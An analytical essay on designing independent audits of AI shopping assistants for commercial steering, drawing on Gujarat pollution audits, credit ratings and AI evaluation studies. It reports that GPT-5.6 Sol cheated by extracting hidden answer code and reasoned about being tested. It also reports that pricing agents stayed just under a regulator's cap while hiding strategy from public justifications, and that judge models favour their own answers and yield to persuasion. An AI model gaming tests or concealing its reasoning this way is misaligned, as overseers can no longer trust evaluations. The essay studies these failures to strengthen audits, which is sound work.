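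Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

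The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the board. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Developers would presumably react the same way, so if a supervisor punished only extreme steering, honest audits would mostly discourage extreme steering.

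### What the experiment can't separate

The treated plants got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from any one of them. The sample was too small to test the changes separately. Readers who cite the experiment as proof that companies shouldn't pay their auditors are overstating the result, since the repeat measurements might have caused most of the improvement.

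Auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy only in the second year. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

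Checks may also help even when the company still pays, though the evidence is tentative. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a plant checked in a surprise visit by the colleges reported more accurately at other plants that hired them.

Higher pay alone seems an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, but that taking the measurements cost them about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore have taken the higher pay and kept inventing numbers.

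Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, a fixed fee and checks on auditors' work each depend on the others. If auditors have a fixed fee but nobody checks their work, a plant can pay them on the side. Checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in customers. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is economic theory, not a result of the experiment.

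### What India adopted

Gujarat made the change permanent in 2015. New software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom, and each plant pays a fixed amount. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, also reports the random allocation and predetermined fee. The plants still pay for the audits, but they can no longer use the money to reward a favourable report.

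India's national government has been less clear. In 2025, twelve years after the Gujarat results appeared, it issued rules on environmental auditors, partly because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Companies can hire an auditor themselves or the authorities can assign one, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules bar auditors with financial or other ties to the company, but leave fees to later guidelines. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* instead describes random assignment of projects. Both accounts may be right if the random draw applies only to audits that the authorities order, but then a plant could still shop around for the audits it buys itself.

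### When borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues the debt usually picks and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. One explanation is that the agencies were pleasing their customers. Another is that they used bad models and would have made the same mistakes no matter who paid them.

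A bad model can make a risky security look safe. Suppose a security pools 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than 1 in 20,000. Now suppose instead that an average of 30% of the loans default in one year out of ten, and only about 2% in the other years. The average default rate is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is now about 1 in 10. An agency that wrongly assumed independence would give this security an excellent rating in good faith.

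Two studies cited by Duflo and her colleagues suggest that payment mattered too. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of pooled security. The team that monitored securities after their release was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. If the models were the only problem, both teams should have made similar mistakes, unless the monitoring team had better tools or newer information.

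Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A bad model alone wouldn't produce that pattern. But the study covered only company ratings, so it can't show how much of the mortgage disaster came from bias.

The evidence suggests that payment by the audited company causes some bias, but not how much it contributes to faulty audits. A steering audit needs to address both this bias and flaws in the test method. Paying auditors from a central pool would not have fixed the text limit that nearly led Maier and colleagues to clear a model that was steering heavily.

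### Evidence from other kinds of audit

Car owners, much like the factories, favour lenient inspectors when they can choose who inspects their car, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that has failed them. Raji, Xu and colleagues collected this and other evidence on how to design audits of algorithms in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They compared 13 audit systems, including those for toys, organic food and nursing homes. In all six that used private third-party auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. All six required auditor accreditation, but only two required auditor rotation.

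Selling other services to the same client can make the conflict worse. Car-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when the consulting firm also sold other services to the company. One study found no such effect on the quality of expert reports about takeovers, so the harm may depend on the kind of work.

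The company can also influence an audit by deciding what it covers. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the questions for its own audit. Its competitor HireVue commissioned an audit that reviewed only the documentation for one of its assessments, then asked people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. A shopping assistant's developer could likewise leave the assistant's questions out of the audit, so even an honest auditor would miss the steering in Li's headphone example.

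Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. They also want an oversight board modeled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States. Studies of that board give some support for letting companies keep paying. Its inspections seem to have improved audit quality, partly because weaker auditors left the market, even though the audited companies still choose and pay their auditors.

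### Who audits the platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, including marketplaces such as AliExpress, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover their algorithms. Raji and colleagues criticised the European Commission's original proposal for calling an auditor independent even though the platform would choose and pay it. Article 37 of the final act still makes the platform pay, but it adds limits. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. One firm can do the job for at most ten years, compared with three in Gujarat.

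The act leaves these auditors much to interpret. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, points out that the act lists categories of risk but doesn't define systemic risk in general. The platform makes the first assessment, and then an auditor it pays decides whether its measures were reasonable. The Commission can leave less to interpretation by publishing guidelines, as it did for elections in 2024 and for the protection of children in 2025.

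Before any of the audit reports were public, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected traditional audit firms to dominate the work. They warned that these firms' standard methods, tight timetables and chains of subcontractors could displace the more ambitious tests that researchers had developed. An accounting firm might, for instance, check that a platform has a procedure for reviewing its recommender system without testing what the system recommends.

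The 2026 reports include a case in which an auditor found against the company paying it. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir were writing on 1 December, before some companies' reports had appeared.

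This is evidence that a company-paid auditor can deliver bad news. But it was an easy case, because Pornhub's refusal was public, EU officials had already asked for age checks, and an auditor who approved would have looked foolish. An auditor who overlooked a hidden payment to a shopping assistant would run much less risk. Pornhub also kept its policy after the first bad report, which recalls the Gujarat manufacturers' complaint that the regulator never acted on the audits.

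Scott and Jahangir note that the reports cover only how the companies perform against the risks named in the act, not whether they are keeping users safe. After reviewing three national elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, Quaritsch concludes that outsiders still know too little about what happens on the platforms to judge whether the measures are sufficient. That is a poor result for a system with yearly audits, although she examined the whole system and not just the auditors.

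None of this has involved an audit of steering. But the act counts a high level of consumer protection among the fundamental rights that platforms must consider, so an auditor could treat steering as a systemic risk. ChatGPT came under these rules too late for the 2026 round. Its first audit could check OpenAI's promise about ads, but only if the auditor decides that the audit covers the promise and gets the access needed to test it.

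### Whether reputation, liability or rotation is enough

Defenders of company-paid audits say that other pressures keep auditors honest. An auditor caught lying loses clients, people harmed by a false report can sue, and a limit on how long an auditor can serve one client gives it less to gain from pleasing that client. Each argument has some support, but these pressures have to outweigh the auditor's incentive to please the company that pays it.

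Suppose an auditor is competing for a developer's five-year contract, worth $1 million a year. If a record of failing clients cuts its chance of winning from 90% to 40%, honesty costs it $2.5 million in expected fees. If a false pass has a 10% chance of coming to light, honesty is more profitable only if the auditor would lose more than $25 million when caught. If the chance is 1%, the loss must exceed $250 million. Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee removes the $2.5 million cost of honesty, because an auditor's verdicts no longer affect who hires it.

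An auditor can benefit from a reputation for accuracy or for leniency. In Gujarat, some auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and another study found that auditors publicly recognized for accuracy reported more accurately, particularly when they had a conflict of interest. But a plant looking for a clean report wants an auditor known for leniency, and the low price of audits suggests that many plants were paying for leniency. The rating agencies also had famous names to protect. Duflo and her colleagues write that concentrated markets should give auditors better incentives, but recent American history suggests that this isn't enough without oversight.

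Liability depends on somebody noticing the harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI company that sells a system to a business customer. The company chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm, and faces a penalty when there is evidence against it. In the model, it makes the system only as auditable as the minimum standard requires. In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 37% when the customer can't easily switch supplier and nobody conducts independent audits. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. These numbers are invented for a theoretical model, but they illustrate why a company can look compliant while doing little to prevent harm.

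Penalties tied to harmful outcomes also help in this model, even when evidence about the company's conduct is weak. But someone has to notice the harmful outcome, and shoppers who are steered rarely do. A large group of them could sue together, but only after someone discovered the steering, which is the auditor's job.

Rotation has the weakest record of the three. Gujarat's three-year limit was in force while auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, probably because a lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could offer the same leniency to the next. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. A study of almost 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. In financial auditing, replacing the lead partner brought few benefits overall, although companies corrected more past accounts in the following two years, which suggests that new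 partners sometimes find errors their predecessors missed. New auditors also need time to learn how the client works, which could take months for a shopping assistant with several models, advertising contracts and a product database.

### Assigning auditors to developers

A version of the Gujarat system for consumer algorithms would charge every large developer a levy, draw its auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, and pay the auditor a fixed fee. Another team would secretly repeat a fifth of the tests. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an audit costs $200,000 and the repeated tests cost the same per test, repeating a fifth of them adds $40,000. Duflo and her colleagues estimated that their package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

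The small number of companies is a bigger problem. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. With five developers and five qualified auditors, each auditor would draw the same developer every five years on average, and could hope to sell it consulting in between. To prevent this, a ban on selling other services would have to last well beyond the audit. California's new law would not prevent this, because it lets an auditor's staff seek work with the developer as soon as the audit ends. Duflo and her colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client is hard to learn about, which would help auditors build expertise but give the two sides more time to become friendly.

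Repeating the tests is also harder for an algorithm than for a factory. A factory's smoke can change in ten days, but the college staff measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the auditors. A developer may have replaced its model before the second test, so it would have to keep a copy of the audited version and its commission settings. The two teams would also need the same audit criterion. If the law lets payment change at most 1% of recommendations, a second test can expose a false report. But if it only requires the developer to take reasonable measures against steering, the first auditor can defend almost any verdict as a matter of judgement.

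## How a developer can influence an algorithmic auditor's criteria

Software that tests a shopping assistant applies the same criterion to every answer and has no contract to lose over a bad result. But people write that criterion, set the test conditions, choose which version of the assistant to test and which judge model scores its answers, and decide whether the developer may dispute the verdict. A developer that influences any of these decisions can improve its result without treating its users any better. There seems to be no documented case of this in an audit of shopping advice. Most of the evidence comes from tests of what AI models can do and from experiments on AI judges in other fields.

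### One recommendation under four criteria

In the earlier worked example, an assistant with a steering weight of 0.5 recommends option B, which is worth 92 to the user and pays a commission of 20, over option A, which is worth 100 and pays nothing. Suppose it also labels B "Sponsored". It could face any of these criteria:

- **No unlabelled ads.** The assistant passes, because it used the label.
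- **Within 10% of the best option.** Anything worth at least 90 passes, and B is worth 92.
- **Within 5% of the best option.** The assistant fails, because B would have to be worth 95.
- **Paired test.** The auditor moves the commission from B to A. A now scores 110 and B scores 92, so the assistant switches to A. It fails, because its choice followed the money.

The last two criteria also differ from each other, since the mistaken assistant in the same example ignores commissions but overestimates B's value.

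| Criterion | Steered assistant recommends B | Mistaken assistant recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabelled ads | Pass | Pass |
| Within 10% of the best | Pass | Pass |
| Within 5% of the best | Fail | Fail |
| Paired test | Fail | Pass |

A tolerance measures how much the user lost, while a paired test measures whether payment changed the choice. Only the paired test detects steering itself, but a user might reasonably want both.

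A developer could argue for the 10% tolerance in good faith, since nobody can measure to within 5% what a hotel is worth to a traveller. But the tolerance would let the developer recommend the highest-paying option within 10% of the best and still pass every audit.

Details that an outsider can't learn from a published limit can matter as much as the limit itself. If the auditor relies on the developer's estimates of value, and the developer puts B at 96, B passes the 5% tolerance. If the tolerance applies to the average loss, an assistant also passes if it recommends options like B in half of all requests and the best option in the rest, because its average loss is 4%. A paired test has a similar weakness. Suppose the limit is 1% of recommendations changed by payment, and only a tenth of the test requests concern products that pay commission. An assistant whose recommendation changes because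 of payment in 8% of those requests passes, because its overall rate is 0.8%.

Any fixed limit also gives the audited company a target. Many of the pollution readings that Gujarat's auditors reported were just under the legal limit, and AI systems can also keep just under a limit. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices for two competing sellers while a simulated regulator intervened. Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive price when the regulator could veto its prices. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level whatever the regulator did, and its notes treated the price cap as a limit to stay just under. Some of the agents' public justifications also left out strategy that appeared in their private notes. The experiment tested pricing, not recommendations, but a recommender trained to maximise revenue could likewise learn to stay just within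 an auditor's limit.

### How to count awkward results

Even when everyone agrees on a measure, someone has to decide how to treat results that don't fit it. On 26 June METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

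| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. It considered none of the three numbers robust, partly because excluding the cheating removed all the data for some of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI did not choose the rule for counting cheating, and the numbers measure the model's ability, not its honesty. But they show how much a developer could gain by influencing a rule that few readers would think to ask about.

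A steering audit would run into similar cases. Suppose an auditor tests an assistant with 1,000 pairs of requests and allows its recommendation to change in at most 1% of them. In eight pairs, the assistant clearly switches to the sponsor's kettle. In 20 others, it recommends two kettles equally when neither maker pays, but only the sponsor's when one does. The assistant fails at 2.8% if the auditor counts those 20 as changes, but passes at 0.8% if she counts only the clear switches. Either rule is defensible, so she should choose one before she sees the results, without asking the developer which it prefers.

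### Test conditions

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

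The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the difference. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the setting at "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

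In July, OpenAI had already argued for similar conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, whereas ChatGPT keeps it, so the test did not measure the product people use. This is a good argument, though a developer that cared only about its score would make the same one. It is unclear whether the post influenced ARC Prize's decision to report a second harness.

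ARC Prize publishes both scores with labels because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Some reports of the scores left out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that it had published the comparison too. OpenAI gave only the 99.9% in the summary of results in its launch announcement.

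These also measure capability, but the same dispute would arise over measures of honesty. A developer of a shopping assistant could ask for a plain test through its API, with no memory and no customer profile, arguing that this treats all companies equally. Such a test might miss most of the steering. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, the models favoured sponsors less when customers seemed poorer, so an audit that used only poorer-sounding customers would have made them look considerably more honest. ChatGPT's API is also a poor substitute for its website. The fairest way to audit steering is therefore probably to test the product as people use it, as OpenAI proposed for puzzles, and the auditor should check for herself how people use it.

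### Choosing which version to enter

A developer that can take a test several times in private may publish only its best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their requests. The site let some companies test unreleased versions privately, and Meta had 27 of them on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

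To see how much luck was involved, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

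The margins of error on those scores were about 20 points either way, so a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 20 points too high by chance.

The Decoder reports that the company behind the site disputes parts of the study, particularly the claim that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. Arena says that all developers may test several versions before release, and that any bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Its policy, updated in September 2025 when the site was called LMArena, also limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

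New votes correct for luck but not for a real fit to the test, because a version that suits the site's voters will keep pleasing them. The site says in its defence that it publishes only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison objects that the site still encourages a company to game the system if the company can try dozens of versions, release the one that scores highest and not disclose the rest.

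The effect on a pass-or-fail audit could be larger. Suppose the limit is again 1%, and an auditor sends 300 paired requests and passes any assistant with three or fewer changed recommendations. An assistant whose true rate is 2%, twice the limit, would pass about 15% of the time. If its developer could run the audit ten times with new random requests and publish only the best result, it would get a pass about 80% of the time, even if every audit were honest and the published report contained no false statement. For the leaderboard, Singh and colleagues propose permanently publishing every result, including those for private versions, and capping how many versions a company may test at once. An audit of steering would need the same rule about publishing results.

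A developer can also train its model on the kinds of questions an evaluator asks. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Chatbot Arena site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no data from the site to 49.9% when 70% of the mixture came from there, with limited benefits on other tasks. A developer that collected the requests from past audits could likewise train its assistant to be honest about the kinds of product that auditors usually ask about.

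Finally, a developer may control what outsiders hear about a test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

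### Whether a judge model favours its own kind

When an audit needs a model to judge answers, the developer might offer its own model or an auditing tool that includes one. That would be convenient, but the judge model might score answers higher when they resemble its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. Because a model's own answer might really be the best, the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank from the other seven models.

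All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the bias, which was then 1.26 places, and showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it by less than a tenth of a place.

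The apparent bias can also depend on how it is measured. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A developer that wanted Terra as the judge could truthfully say that Terra scored its own answers harshly. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so their study shows that the judges disagree in ways that favor their own answers, but not which judges are right.

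If an auditor replaces the developer's model with another from the same family, the new judge may still favor the developer's model. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older, freely downloadable models judged one another's answers, but no model judged its own. A family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and this statistically accounted for much of the effect, though the study can't prove that it was the cause. Changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes. Answer order had a larger effect, as swapping it reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. An auditor has to show the judges both orders, because otherwise whoever sets the order may decide the result.

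The study closest to shopping, Żatuchin's (2026) *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found little sign that models favour their own writing in particular. It reanalysed an experiment in which five models, all released by 2024, chose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.3 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, which could easily be chance. The reanalysis would probably have detected a preference of five points. But all five models favoured AI-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and asks readers to bear that in mind.

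These studies don't necessarily conflict, because ranking long medical answers differs from choosing between two product descriptions, and the studies used models of different ages. Żatuchin's review of earlier work includes a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Some current models seem to favour their own work, but an auditor would have to measure this for the particular judge and task.

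A bias that models from different companies share, such as favoring model-written text, could be harder to deal with than self-preference. An auditor can avoid self-preference by using a competitor's model as the judge. But if an assistant recommends a kettle because a model wrote its description, a judge model from any company might rate the choice as reasonable.

A paired test removes part of the problem. Suppose an accurate judge scores an assistant's neutrality at 3.8 out of 5 when no seller pays and 3.4 when one does, while a lenient judge adds 0.4 to both scores. If the assistant must score at least 3.7 when a seller pays, it fails with the accurate judge and passes with the lenient one. If payment may lower the score by at most 0.2, the assistant fails with both judges, because both find a drop of 0.4. The paired test only works if the judge is equally lenient in both cases. A judge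 that gave higher scores to the style the assistant used for sponsored products would still hide the steering.

### Arguing with the auditor

Auditors make mistakes, so an audited company should usually get a chance to respond. It may point out that the auditor tested an old version of the algorithm or misread a contract, but it may also persuade the auditor to drop a correct finding.

The writer Rohit Krishnan describes trying this in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. His 150 simulated cases involved purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about AI models.

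1. One model, the actor, made a decision and submitted evidence for it. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the written policy required.
2. A second model, the auditor, gave a first verdict in private.
3. In most versions of the experiment, the actor then responded.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict.
5. A scorer checked whether the response had contained any new evidence that the rules allowed.

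Krishnan measured how often the auditor first objected to a decision and then approved it, with or without caveats, even though the actor had supplied no new evidence. He reports a rate of 12%. It fell to 4% when he reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence. In 25 cases where the actor could not respond, the auditor never wrongly approved a decision.

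In one type of failure, an auditor noticed that an AI model had met its overall target but performed badly for small businesses. The actor conceded the point but argued that disclosing the weakness and testing it later would be enough. The auditor approved, treating the missing evidence as a caveat. If an audit found that commissions had changed 3% of a developer's recommendations, the developer could likewise offer to disclose and monitor the problem.

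The post is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does. It doesn't say how many cases lie behind the 12% and the 4%, or whether they are shares of all cases or only of those in which the auditor first objected. If each came from 25 cases, they would represent three cases and one, and the reminder's apparent benefit could be luck. Even if the true rate without a response were also 12%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases. The post also doesn't name the models and isn't peer-reviewed.

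A much larger study found the same weakness. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Asking the same question again with trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted objections altered 25% to 71%, and a second AI that adapted its arguments altered 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, most changes moved the verdict away from it, including 70% of the changes made in response to the adaptive AI.

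The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. When they repeated one task with ordinary cases, scripted objections worked 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive opponent did about as well as before. None of the tasks involved shopping. The best warning sign was disagreement among the nine judges before anyone had argued with them, so an auditor could use a panel of judges to find the verdicts that need human review.

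The simplest defence is to stop the developer from talking to the auditor, and most judge models today do give a single verdict without hearing objections. But then nobody corrects the auditor's mistakes. Krishnan considers a rule under which an auditor who has objected that a fact is unproven may approve only if the company proves it or the auditor withdraws the objection and explains why. He worries that the rule is too strict, since a good argument sometimes changes how existing evidence should be read. This seems a smaller problem for steering, where most disputes are about facts. If a developer says that a commission did not cause a change, the auditor can move the commission and run the request again.

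### Systems that behave differently when tested

All of these criteria assume that the assistant treats an auditor as it would treat a customer. Volkswagen's emissions software, a defeat device of the kind described earlier, is the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. The laboratory results were accurate but were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

An AI system might do something similar without its developer planning it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, but said it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. It was writing about catastrophic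 risks, and there seems to be no public evidence that a shopping assistant has recognised an audit of its recommendations.

### How human auditors compare

Audits by people have many of the same weaknesses. Gujarat's auditors were more lenient towards factories that had chosen them, HireVue commissioned an audit of only one of its assessments, and some New York employers kept their bias audits private, much as a company might not disclose its worst versions' scores on a leaderboard. Human readers also disagree with one another. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three labellers for poor quality, and the other two still agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

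There is also no good evidence that people are harder to persuade. *Jagged Judges* had no human comparison group and notes that it can't show how people would have done under the same pressure. Krishnan compares his auditors to the human auditors at Enron and in Gujarat. He writes that models have no careers or client lunches, but that the information someone gives them can have a similar effect.

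The main difference between software and a human auditor is that anyone with a copy of the software can practise on it. A developer with the judge model and its instructions could try thousands of answers or explanations and use whichever worked. A human inspector would notice so many attempts. A weakness in one popular judge model would also affect every audit that used it, whereas human auditors make different mistakes from one another.

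The public also benefits from being able to copy an AI judge. Ansari and colleagues measured GPT-5.6 Sol's bias by having it rank the same 620 sets of answers as seven other judges, which would be impractical with a human auditor such as a partner at an accounting firm. If the auditor publishes the judge and its instructions, outsiders can look for bias, which they can't do if only the developer has them. The developer can rehearse for the audit in either case, which is one more reason to keep the test requests secret and change them often.

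## Dividing the audit so that no single party controls it

A developer can lobby a supervisor, hire a lenient auditor or tune its algorithm in advance to pass a judge model, but doing all three would be harder. Several proposals therefore divide the audit so that one party writes the criterion and others run the tests, pay for them, publish the results and penalize the steering of consumers.

Professional auditors already distinguish some of these roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the audit firm BABL AI, separates the party responsible for a system, the evaluator that measures it, the party that engages the evaluator and the intended user of the report. If OpenAI hired a firm to check ChatGPT's advertising, OpenAI would be both the responsible party and the engaging party. If a regulator hired the firm, the firm would have to satisfy the regulator instead of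 OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on catastrophic risk, would divide the work among four parties, according to an article in the newsletter amuse on X, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The developer would write a safety framework, a licensed organisation would judge whether it is adequate, and the Department of Commerce would license those organisations. GAO, Congress's audit office, would examine the market for assessors every year, including its capacity and independence. *National AI Rules* warns of bottlenecks, arguing that if only three firms could inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban on bridges. Adding parties also means that each can blame the others when the audit fails.

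### Criteria with published reasons

Whoever writes the criterion for an audit can spoil it by making the criterion weak, even if everyone else does their part honestly. One remedy is to publish the criterion, the reasons for it and the alternatives its writers rejected. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists similar suggestions from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises organisations to document how they chose their metrics, which ones they considered but did not use, and why they will leave some risks unmeasured.

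In the earlier example, a steered assistant passed a criterion that accepted any option within 10% of the best one, but failed a paired test. Under NIST's advice, a body that chose the 10% tolerance would have to explain why it had rejected the paired test, and a consumer group could challenge the explanation. Nonnecke (2024) argues in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that how an auditor turns a risk into something measurable determines which risks nobody investigates. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, found that even outside checks often measured companies against their own goals (Computer Weekly, *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*).

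Publishing reasons makes lobbying easier to see, but doesn't pay consumer groups to answer it. A criterion can also be flawed without any lobbying, because its parts are inconsistent. Suppose a criterion lets payment change at most 1% of an assistant's recommendations, and lets at most 5% of its answers hide a sponsorship. If a developer has two versions that both fail and sends each user to one of them at random, the combined results could still meet both limits.

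| Version | Recommendations changed by payment | Answers hiding a sponsorship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.8% | 0% | Fail |
| Y | 0% | 8% | Fail |
| Half of users get X, half get Y | 0.9% | 4% | Pass |

The developer has improved neither version. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can design incentives that prevent this, keeping out every failing provider and no passing one, only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (In mathematical terms, the set of failing results must be closed and convex.) A checklist usually lacks this property, but a single limit on changed recommendations has it. If two systems change 2% and 3% of recommendations and both exceed the limit, any mixture of them does too, because its rate lies between theirs.

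The regulator could close the gap by combining the limits. She could divide the first percentage by 1 and the second by 5, add the results, and fail any assistant whose total reaches 1. The mixture scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and fails. But a single version with rates of 0.6% and 3%, which met both original limits, scores 1.2 and fails too. It would be better for an auditor with inside access to find out how many versions are running and test each one.

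### Tests the developer hasn't seen

The criterion can be public while the test cases stay secret. A developer can know the 1% limit without knowing which kettles the auditor will ask about, so it can't train its assistant to behave well on those requests alone.

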